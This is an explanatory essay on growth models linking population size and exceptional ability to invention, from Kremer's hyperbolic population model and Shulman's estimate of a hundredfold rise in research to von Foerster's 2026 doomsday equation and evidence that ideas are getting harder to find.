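# Could far more people with augmented minds produce far higher output? Growth models based on exceptional ability, and their limits

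## The claim, and an estimate of a hundredfold rise in research

Several theories of economic growth tie the pace of invention to the number of people who could be inventing. Some treat a small group of exceptionally able people as the most important. If these theories are roughly right, a world with many more people, and with mental abilities well above today's average, could produce many times today's output. The open questions are how many times, and whether a shortage of something other than people and talent would limit output first.

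Output means the total value of the goods and services that people produce in a year. Economists call the world's total output gross world product, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that it will be $222.8 trillion in 2026. That figure uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries than in rich ones. At market exchange rates, the same output comes to $126.3 trillion. If the world had ten times as many people with the same average income, total output would be ten times higher, but output per person would be the same.

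The usual explanation for why extra people could make others richer starts from the difference between rival and nonrival goods. A tractor is rival because only one farmer can drive it at a time, while a method of rotating crops is nonrival because any number of farmers can follow it at once. If population doubles and the number of tractors stays the same, there are half as many tractors per person, but everyone can still use every idea. The economist Kremer (1993) concluded that even if a person's chance of discovering something does not depend on how many others there are, a larger population makes more discoveries in total, and everyone benefits from them. Growth theorists have built on this since a 1990 paper by Paul Romer, which the economist Kevin Kuruc says put "increasing returns to scale" at the centre of the field, meaning that doubling both people and resources more than doubles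 output.

Scarce land has the opposite effect. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, and economists call a world Malthusian if population rises until income falls to the level at which people just replace themselves. The carrying capacity is the largest population that the available land, energy and technology can sustain. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, combine shareable knowledge and scarce resources in one model. With their baseline numbers, the gain from ideas outweighs the loss from crowding, so a larger population has higher income per person. They leave open what happens if a larger population depletes natural resources, or if ecosystems provide benefits that everyone shares, such as lower global temperatures.

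In this argument, exceptional ability means the upper tail, the small share of a population far above the average. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. On a normal curve, one person in 10,000 scores above about 156, which is 800,000 people in a population of eight billion.

### More people, more inventors

The argument dates back at least to 1682, when William Petty, one of the first English writers on economics, thought that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to turn up among four million people than among four hundred. Its best-known modern version comes from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, and Kremer credits both.

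Kuznets had made the point by 1960, in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, and he returned to it in a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, *Population and Economic Growth* (Kuznets 1967). He asked why, if human beings were the architects of past growth, a larger number of them should lead to slower growth in income per person. More people means "more creators and producers" of both familiar goods and new knowledge. The historical record looked encouraging. In Europe and the lands that Europeans settled, population grew by 9.5% per decade between 1750 and 1960, compared with 1.4% per decade over the previous 750 years. Income per person in the developed countries meanwhile grew by about 17.5% per decade, roughly ten times the pre-modern rate.

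Kuznets thought that advancing knowledge had driven both population growth and income growth. He did not conclude that the first had caused the second, since some countries got rich with fast population growth and others with slow. He also thought that rapid population growth might well be an obstacle in the poor countries of the 1960s. But he rejected the Malthusian assumption that technology cannot keep ahead of scarce resources, and held that 175 years of experience had refuted it. Even so, he looked only three or four decades ahead, and he conceded that if humanity stays on one planet, its population must eventually stop growing.

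Simon (1996) made a bolder claim in *The Ultimate Resource 2*, a long attack on the idea that the world was overpopulated. In the chapter *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, he calls the knowledge that additional people contribute the most important economic effect of population growth, large enough in the long run to outweigh all its costs. Part of his evidence is the work of Robert Solow and Edward Denison, who each calculated how much of economic growth the increase in capital and labour could explain. Both were left with a large residual that they could attribute only to better technique. Simon admits that some of his other evidence is looser, such as the observation that early high civilisations arose in Europe, Asia and South America but not in sparsely populated Australia.

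An obvious objection is that China and India, with the most people, should have led the world in technology. Simon replies that poor countries can educate only a small share of their people, so their effective number of inventors is much smaller than their population. To explain why they stayed poor, he follows David Hume, who thought Europe's many small competing states had kept any one authority from stifling new ideas, while China was one empire under one law. Simon concedes a lot here, since population becomes one input among several and does little without schooling and the freedom to use it.

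Simon also treats scientific geniuses, "if that term is meaningful", as just one part of the process. His inventors are people like the supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat, or the Cornish tin miners who bid against each other for stretches of the mine and became expert geologists because their pay depended on it. He spends almost a page on an Illinois factory worker and a professional drywaller who together designed a motorised machine for lifting ceiling panels. If Simon is right, what matters is how many people have a job to improve and a reason to improve it.

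Other writers focused on the upper tail of the ability distribution. Human Progress' *More People Mean More Genius Innovators* (2025) gives one of the simplest versions of this argument. If Leonardo da Vinci was the ablest of the 450 million people alive in his time, the normal curve gives him an IQ of around 188, and today's eight billion people should include 18 like him. The article names Elon Musk as one and suggests that the other 17 may have been born in places that gave them no chance. A reader commented that plenty of stable places with good schools have not produced many Leonardos either.

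The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the same reasoning to an extreme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our present technology for communicating and coordinating, but a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein arises at least once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth's 7,000 trillion inhabitants would include at least 700,000 of them at the same time, along with vast numbers of people only slightly less gifted. New technology would arrive "at a furious pace". Bostrom used this thought experiment to illustrate what he calls collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, such a system does best at tasks that people can split into parts and work on in parallel, and it improves with either more minds or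 better organisation. Extra people help less with a task such as finding one fact on the internet. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

In the forum discussion under the guide, a reader immediately objected to MegaEarth. The reader pointed out that Europe had Newton in 1700 with fewer than 200 million people, and that the world may now have a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's day but doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. By the reader's own unpublished count, major advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The reader blamed organisation, because science can always add researchers but they have limited attention for each other's work. Others thought the early scientists had picked the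 easy problems. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first Nobel-winning experiments needed a flake, a substrate and a few wires, whereas a publishable result some years later required several flawless layers stacked very precisely. Another participant noted that Athens comes up in such arguments only because it had Aristotle. As one participant said, nobody in the discussion had data that could tell the explanations apart. Better institutions might fix a shortage of attention, but if the problems themselves keep getting harder, a larger population will have to put in more effort to maintain the same rate of progress.

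### Shulman's estimate, factor by factor

Bostrom picked a million as a round number, for effect. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of humanity, tried to estimate a multiple from things that already exist. He wanted to know whether humanity could ever colonise the stars. Nobody can say how hard it is to build an interstellar probe until someone seriously tries, but we can say something about how much effort humanity could eventually put into trying.

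Shulman imagined technology freezing at about its 2011 level for long enough that Malthusian growth and competition take full effect. The population grows until food is so expensive that people can afford only enough children to replace themselves. People with higher incomes have more children. Institutions that make countries rich spread through migration, imitation or conquest. The freeze ensures that any increase in output comes from wider use of what people already know how to do.

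Shulman began with income. Gross world product in 2011 was $80.33 trillion at purchasing power parity, or about $12,000 per person, while Sweden produced $40,900 per person. He chose Sweden because it is rich without being an oil state or a city-state. Raising the world average to the Swedish level would multiply output by 3.4, to $273.91 trillion.

Sweden also spends an unusually large share of its output on research and development, 3.62% in 2009. The world as a whole spent $1.276 trillion that year, about 1.6% of the 2011 output figure. With Swedish incomes and Sweden's research share, the world would spend $9.9 trillion, almost eight times as much. On a logarithmic scale, a little under half of that increase comes from the higher share and the rest from higher income.

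Shulman then assumed that population would grow eightfold, to 56 billion. Rising food prices would make this possible. People would give up meat, freeing the very large share of the world's crops now fed to animals, and biofuels would become too wasteful to produce. Farmers would plough more land, waste less and adopt yield-raising methods that are unprofitable at present prices. Shulman also counted on poor countries' farms catching up with those of the United States and Australia, and on further gains from ordinary selective breeding, which he classed as an existing technique.

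The last factor is enhancement. Income runs in families even in northern Europe, where children's incomes depend less on their parents' than in the United States. Twin studies there estimate the heritability of income, the share of its variation associated with genetic differences, at close to 0.5. Shulman thought that average income "could easily be doubled" if embryo selection, or even just donated sperm and eggs, made the typical genome as favourable to productivity as those now in the upper tail. In the Malthusian setting, the practice would then spread, because eventually only enhanced people could earn enough to feed a family. Better ways of raising children would spread the same way, through imitation and larger families.

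Shulman gave these factors and concluded that research spending would be more than a hundred times ours, but he did not show the multiplication. The running totals below, after the Swedish figures, come from multiplying his inputs.

| Change | Factor for output | World output (trillion 2011 dollars) | Factor for research | Research spending (trillion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 80.33 | | 1.276 |
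| Swedish income everywhere | 3.4 | 273.91 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Swedish research share everywhere | 1 | 273.91 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Population of 56 billion | 8 | about 2,190 | 8 | about 79 |
| Enhancement | 2 | about 4,380 | 2 | about 159 |
| Whole change | about 55 | | about 124 | |

Without enhancement, research spending would still rise 62-fold rather than 124-fold, because most of the increase comes from ending poverty and from population growth. Shulman thought this doubling might understate what enhancement would do for science. People with one-in-10,000 scores on cognitive tests are much more likely than others to win tenure at a leading university or to take out patents. If discovery depends heavily on such people, making them common should raise scientific output by more than it raises ordinary income. Shulman did not estimate the size of this extra effect, and the 124-fold figure does not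 include it.

Shulman also noted that doubling individual incomes need not double what society produces. Some of the return to intelligence and education comes from beating other people to a job, which adds nothing to total output. But differences in education and test scores between countries go with much larger differences in income than the same gaps do within a country. This is partly because wealth improves schooling and test scores, but he thought it probably also reflects benefits that able people bring to those around them. He did not estimate the size of either effect.

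A hundredfold rise in research spending would also mean less than a hundredfold rise in researchers, because researchers' pay rises with everybody else's. If enhancement doubles what a researcher costs, the 124-fold rise in spending pays for 62 times as many researchers, assuming today's researchers already cost what Swedish ones do. If their cost instead matches the world average now and climbs to the Swedish level as the world gets richer, the figure is about 18. Most research happens in rich countries, so the true figure is probably nearer 62. These researchers would be abler than today's, which the higher pay is supposed to reflect.

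Shulman then multiplied the rise in research by the time available. The scientific and industrial revolutions are a few hundred years old, and the Earth has about a billion years before the ageing Sun ruins it. Fossil fuels will not last, but solar power can continue for the whole period, and in 2012 it already cost only a few times as much. A hundred times the research, over a span thousands or millions of times longer, would put a great deal of effort into interstellar travel. Shulman was arguing against people who accept that colonising the galaxy is physically possible but say it will almost certainly never happen, "not in a million years". He thought that, given these numbers, the burden of proof was on them. Whether the right multiple is 124 or 40 hardly matters for this argument, though it would matter a lot for a forecast of output.

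His caveats mostly concern whether the world would take this path. Doing so would require far more renewable energy, desalination and recycling. Poor countries have made massive but erratic progress in catching up over the past century. Populations are now shrinking in rich countries and growing in poor ones, and welfare states, migration policy and war interfere with Malthusian pressure. Catastrophe or social decay could end the process early. He also called the freeze unrealistic, since a world with that much research would keep changing.

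### The same sum with 2026 output

World output has grown by about 46% since 2011, after inflation. That estimate compounds the IMF's average growth rate of 2.4% a year over 2008–17 with its yearly rates since then, including the projection for 2026. The dollar figure rose much more, from $80.33 trillion to the $222.8 trillion given in the same IMF publication, but much of that rise comes from inflation and revised comparisons of prices between countries. After allowing for the 46% growth, Shulman's final output of $4,380 trillion is about 37 times present output instead of 55. The IMF growth rates weight countries at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity gives more weight to poorer countries, which have grown faster, so the true multiple is probably a little lower.

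The IMF's table covers only output, so estimating research spending requires another assumption, about research's share of output. If the world still devotes 1.6% of its output to research, it will spend about $3.5 trillion in 2026, and Shulman's final research budget is 85 times as large in real terms. If the share has risen to 2%, present spending is closer to $4.5 trillion, and Shulman's budget is 68 times as large.

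The freeze could equally start in 2026, with the world catching up to today's Sweden, which is richer than the Sweden of 2011. A population of 56 billion is a bit under seven times the present one. If Sweden's lead over the world average were the same as in 2011, output would rise 46-fold, to around $10,000 trillion in current dollars, and research spending would rise between 83-fold and 105-fold, depending again on research's present share of output. Sweden's lead has probably narrowed, so these figures are probably too high. The estimate for research is lower than the earlier 124-fold mostly because some of the growth has already taken place, as one should expect if part of the estimate consists of poor countries catching up.

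### What the estimate takes for granted

Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them passes straight through to the result: if the Earth can hold only four times as many people as in 2011, the 124 becomes 62. The estimate, and the larger claim that such a world would produce far more than ours, rest on these assumptions:

- Every country can reach Swedish income with technology that already exists.
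- The Earth can feed, water and power 56 billion people.
- Incomes can stay at the Swedish level, or twice that, while population grows eightfold, even though Malthusian growth continues until income stops it.
- Enhancement works, nearly everyone comes to have it, and the extra income it brings is extra production and not a larger slice of the same total.
- A world that spends 3.62% of its output on research can find enough useful research to spend it on.
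- More research spending means more research effort, and more effort means more new ideas, at a rate that does not fall away too badly as ideas get harder to find.
- Very able people account for a disproportionate share of discovery, and a world with more of them would find them, train them and pay attention to their work.
- Laboratories, machines, materials and whatever else researchers and workers need can expand along with their numbers.
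- The gains do not get in each other's way, so that it is legitimate to multiply them.
- No physical limit, on energy or on the heat that its use gives off, stops the expansion before it is complete.

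## How population and technology raised each other through history

Shulman held technology fixed and let population catch up with it. Over most of history both grew, because better techniques fed more people, who in turn improved the techniques. In 1993 Kremer expressed this loop in two equations and checked them against population estimates that go back a million years.

The first equation describes production:

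Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so Kremer sets T to 1, which leaves Y = A p^α. Dividing by p gives income per person, y = A p^(α−1). Since α is less than 1, a larger population lowers income per person if technology stays the same, because more people work the same land.

Kremer then makes this world Malthusian. If ȳ is the income at which people just replace themselves, each level of technology supports a population of:

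p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

The number 1−α is land's share of output. Kremer thinks a third is a generous estimate, since landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some things besides farming. With a share of a third, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology raises the sustainable population eightfold. Carrying capacity in this model therefore changes with technology. By this equation, the rise from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800 needed technology to get only about six times better.

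In the same equation, Shulman's eightfold population halves income per person if technology and farmland stay fixed, or lowers it by about a fifth if land's share is only a tenth. Shulman avoids this fall by assuming that farmers still have spare land and many known methods to put to use.

The second equation describes invention. To the assumption that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population, Kremer adds that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. With g for research productivity per person:

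growth rate of A = g p

Population depends on technology raised to the power 1/(1−α), so it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology does:

growth rate of p = g p/(1−α)

Under exponential growth the percentage rate stays constant. Here it rises with population itself. Writing c for g/(1−α), the equation becomes dp/dt = c p², and if population starts at p₀ the solution is:

p(t) = 1/(1/p₀ − c t)

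The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(c p₀), and at that date population is infinite. This happens in finite time because each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite period. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth.

In this model, population grows because technology has improved, so income stays the same. If a government raises the birth rate without new technology, people become poorer and may invent less. Kremer calculates that total invention would fall only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. Like Simon, he thinks poverty could explain why China and India produced so little research. He also shows that if ideas get harder to find as technology advances, growth still speeds up as population rises, but less steeply.

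### A million years of population estimates

Kremer's main test used 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990, with most of the population figures taken from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth per year, and that the fitted line passed through the origin, as the model requires. If technology had improved independently of population, the size of the population and its later growth rate should have been unrelated. Kremer also estimated the power of population that best explained growth, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4, compared with 1 in the simple model.

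The last column below multiplies each population by Kremer's 0.524% per billion.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate (%) | Yearly growth on Kremer's line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
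| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The regression line fits well from the Middle Ages to 1900. In the early farming millennia it is off by a factor of more than ten, but growth rates then were so small next to modern ones that the error hardly affects the regression. The good overall fit therefore comes mostly from the last few centuries. Kremer did get nearly the same slope using only the periods after 200 BC. In some versions of the test, the relationship disappears from the start of Rome's decline in the second century until about 1000, then around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and again in the early seventeenth century, when the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty coincided.

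Population estimates for dates before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and scholars disagree widely. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million people, while Edward Deevey, another of Kremer's sources, estimates 86.5 million. For the start of the Christian era, estimates run from 133 million to 300 million. Kremer repeated the test on three other series, and population remained significant in all of them. He also points out that random errors should weaken his result, because an underestimate at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. A bigger danger is that the compilers may have filled gaps using their own idea of how population must have grown, in which case the regression would only reflect that idea. Kremer thought that if McEvedy and Jones had such an idea, it was that population grew in bursts after great inventions, with lulls in between, which is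 not his model.

In 2020 David Roodman did a similar analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, using output from 10,000 BC to 2019 instead of population. He left out earlier data as too conjectural. He quotes McEvedy and Jones defending their population estimates: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." His output series is not independent evidence for the early period, though. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so early output is little more than population multiplied by a constant. His first figure, for example, is 4 million people times $400 each.

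Roodman improved the equation by adding random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect everything that came after it. He ran 10,000 simulated histories, and the actual path of output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Then he gave the model only the data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. So a single equation for twelve thousand years misses two changes: nineteenth-century growth looks like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower than the earlier pattern implies.

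The fitted model still has output reaching infinity around 2047, give or take 16 years, with essentially no chance of avoiding it. Roodman did not believe this, but he concluded that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might collapse as easily as explode.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares separate regions, so it does not need a long series of estimates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

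In 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas, five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farms and elaborate calendars, and then by Australia, with its hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came fourth. Its people had no boomerangs, spear-throwers, stone tools with handles or way to make fire, and they had lost the skill of making bone tools. Flinders Island came last, its population having died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

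Kremer also tried to predict how densely people lived in each region. He chose the value of c that gives the right density for the Old World and then calculated the others:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
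| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 | none given |

The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six, and the value of c is more than six times the one from the population series. Kremer attributes some of this to poor estimates for 10,000 BC and to counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World when little technology crossed the Sahara. He concedes that the simple equations may also be part of the cause. The sample is only five regions, which differed in climate, soil and native plants as well as in size. I would put more weight on the loss of bone tools in Tasmania than on the 1 in 120 figure, because the loss is direct evidence that a small, isolated population can lose techniques.

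### Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) noticed the hyperbola before Kremer. In *Doomsday*, they fitted one to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and had no economic model. They started from the standard equation for fruit flies in a milk bottle, in which crowding slows growth until the population levels off, and reversed the effect of crowding. They reasoned that because people can communicate, a larger population could act as a coalition and play a better game against nature.

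Von Foerster and his colleagues found that the best fit for population was 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, with that number raised to the power 0.99. Kremer's model has a power of exactly 1, so the two curves are almost the same. His regression line, starting from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, reaches infinity at a similar date, 2023. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday, the date when the formula gives an infinite population, to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They thought technology would keep up with the demand for food, as it always had, so later generations would have enough to eat but would be "squeezed to death".

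The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population researcher Joel Cohen of Rockefeller University says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks its discussion section makes clear that he expected something to keep the population within bounds.

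The formula's predictions stayed close for three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. After that, the predictions became far too high. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. For the start of 2024 it gives 63 billion people, almost eight times the actual number. The predicted doomsday, November 13, 2026, passed last month with about 8.3 billion people alive and the population growing by less than 1% a year.

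### Why the curve broke

The population fell below the curve because people had fewer children as they got richer, not because they ran out of food or room. In this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first, birth rates follow, and population growth slows.

Kremer's fuller model includes the eventual fall in population growth. The simple version assumes that population rises at once to whatever level technology can support, but people can only have children so fast. Because technology improves faster as the population grows, it eventually outpaces population growth, and income per person starts to rise. At low incomes, extra money means more surviving children. Past a certain level, it lowers population growth instead, which ends the hyperbolic growth that the feedback between population and technology had produced, though technology continues to improve.

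Richer people may want fewer children because parents with higher wages give up more income for each hour they spend on childcare. Kremer cites an early paper by Oded Galor and David Weil on a version of this in which growth raises women's wages relative to men's. In their later *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), Galor and Weil add that fast technical change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on schooling each one. In this explanation, the same change that reduced the number of potential inventors also made them better educated.

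Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a historical loop in which more ideas raised output, more output raised population, and more people produced more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop, because extra output now makes people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson asks whether machines that can do human work, and that people can copy as output grows, would restore it.

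World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to Roodman. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts it at 0.83% for 2026. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the head of the UN's population division put the chance of a peak before 2100 at about 80% and called this a major change from the projections of a decade earlier.

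Some economists expect the peak much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, forecast a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese press report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women now have an average of about 2.2 children or fewer, which is probably too few to replace the current generation. Fertility is still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, and they found no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any of them. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the fall to modern life, which makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third.

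Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just above two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as ways to do this. The world average has since fallen to roughly that number, mostly because people chose to have smaller families.

Falling birth rates are a problem for Shulman's scenario, which needs Malthusian growth to resume and continue until there are 56 billion people. He could answer that a few groups who keep having large families at high incomes would be enough, since their descendants would eventually outnumber everyone else's. A few decades of falling birth rates can't refute that. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have fallen in rich and poor countries and across religions, so there is no obvious candidate for such a group. Any recovery would also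 have to start from a smaller population than the UN expects.

### Does a larger population only make history run faster?

Kremer's second equation also supplies an objection to the whole argument for more people. If technology grows at rate g p, then the total improvement over any period depends only on how many person-years people live during it:

ln A(t) − ln A(0) = g × (person-years lived)

A population of ten billion over a century and a population of one billion over a thousand years both add up to a trillion person-years, and both end up with the same technology. So if the total number of lives humanity will ever contain is fixed, having more people alive at once only makes the same progress happen sooner. The hundred-billionth person has the same technology either way, but may be worse off in the larger population because ten times as many people share the land. If land's share of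 output is a third, that person's income would be less than half as high.

But the total number of people who will ever live is probably not fixed. The timing of an asteroid impact or the Sun's ageing doesn't depend on population, so if something like that ends human history, more people in each century means more people altogether, and more ideas. The objection is stronger if human inventions are more likely to end humanity. A larger population would then make the dangerous discovery sooner, and the number of people who live before it may be about the same.

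The arithmetic also depends on people inventing just as well apart as together. Kuznets thought they do better together, because a larger population allows more specialisation and closer intellectual contact, and he pointed to how much innovation happens in cities. Kremer roughly calculated, from the historical pattern and modern growth rates, that research output rises with population to the power of 1.2. Ten times as many people would then do almost 16 times as much research per year, so they would produce over 50% more in a century than the smaller population would in a millennium. This estimate rests on crude inputs, and duplicated research would lower it. Tasmania's loss of bone tools also suggests that the number of people alive at one time matters, since a very small population can forget techniques as well as discover them over a thousand years.

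Most of the claimed gain in yearly output comes from inventing things sooner. If a larger population reaches in 2100 the technology that a smaller one would reach in 2900, output in 2100 is higher, even if both would eventually make the same inventions.

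## How much output more researchers buy

Kremer's second equation assumes that an invention improves technology by the same percentage no matter how much people already know. If that were true, 124 times the research effort would make technology improve 124 times as fast for as long as the effort lasted. Most growth economists now doubt this assumption, because research effort has risen enormously over the past century and the growth rate has not.

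The main alternative is semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In this theory ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so lasting growth in income per person needs a research effort that keeps growing. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reduces the theory to two main equations. The first describes production:

Y = A^σ L_y

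Y is output, A is the level of technology, and L_y is the number of people making goods. σ measures how strongly output responds to technology. With the same workers, 10% better technology raises output by 10% if σ is 1 and by about 5% if σ is 0.5. The model leaves out land and machines for simplicity.

The second equation is the idea production function:

growth rate of A = R^λ A^(−β)

R is research effort. The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating work by pursuing the same discovery. Doubling the number of researchers makes technology improve twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time technology doubles, the percentage by which the same researchers improve it each year is divided by 2^β, so it falls to an eighth if β is 3.

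Suppose technology is growing at a steady rate g_A. Then R^λ A^(−β) = g_A, and rearranging gives:

A = (R^λ/g_A)^(1/β)

Technology is therefore proportional to R^(λ/β). Income per person is proportional to A^σ, as long as the share of people doing research stays the same, so it rises with research effort as:

income per person ∝ R^γ, where γ = λσ/β

With λ = σ = 1 and β = 3, γ is a third, so doubling the number of researchers raises income per person by 26%, and doubling income per person takes eight times as many researchers. In the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at rate n, so income per person grows at rate γn. If the population grows by 1% a year, income per person grows by a third of a percent a year.

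In this model, a one-off increase in researchers permanently raises income by a fixed factor, but raises growth only temporarily. Growth falls back to γn because the faster progress uses up the easier ideas. The relevant number of researchers is the world total, since ideas cross borders. As Jones says, nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only through its own inventions.

Paul Romer's 1990 model is the case β = 0, in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. A constant number of researchers is then enough for exponential growth, and doubling that number permanently doubles the growth rate. If growth rises from 1% to 2% a year, then after a century income is 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been, and after two centuries it is more than seven times. Romer knew that discoveries might get harder, but he saw "no evidence from recent history" that opportunities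 for research were diminishing.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and two colleagues tested Romer's assumption by dividing productivity growth by research effort. If β is zero, this ratio, which they call research productivity, should stay constant. For the United States, they used the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. They measured effort by dividing national spending on research, software and other creative work by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

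In the United States, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while productivity growth was flat or falling. Growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. At that rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

Research productivity has not been constant across the whole economy, as it would have been if new products made up for slowing progress within each existing one. But researchers may have spread over more and more products, so that effort on each one has not grown. To check this, Bloom and colleagues looked at single technologies and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. This growth of roughly 35% a year held steady for over four decades, but each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers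 as in the early 1970s.

They calculated β for each case by comparing how fast research productivity fell with how fast the technology improved. Where the table gives a range, they calculated β in more than one way.

| Case | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
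| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Listed US firms | three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

Chips have the lowest β apart from one of the two cotton figures, because they improved so quickly. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell more slowly, by 5% a year, but growth was only about 1.5%. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept hiring researchers even as their productivity fell.

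Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. Chips became some 32 million times denser after the early 1970s, and going from 32 million to 64 million unsurprisingly takes more people than going from one to two. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, saying a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection is right for chips, because with β at 0.2 the same number of researchers add far more transistors per year than they used to. But it is wrong for the whole economy, because the estimate of β for the United States is well above 1, and at any value above 1 even equal absolute improvements take more and more work.

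Jones rounds the estimate of β for the whole economy to 3, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Bloom and colleagues' figure as 3.1 and also cites a revision to 2.4. All of these assume that λ is 1. The historical record mainly fixes the ratio of β to λ, because research effort grew about three times as fast as technology. The record is equally consistent with ideas getting harder quickly (β = 3, λ = 1) and with ideas getting harder more slowly while researchers duplicate a lot of work (β = 1.5, λ = 0.5).

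### Other explanations for flat growth

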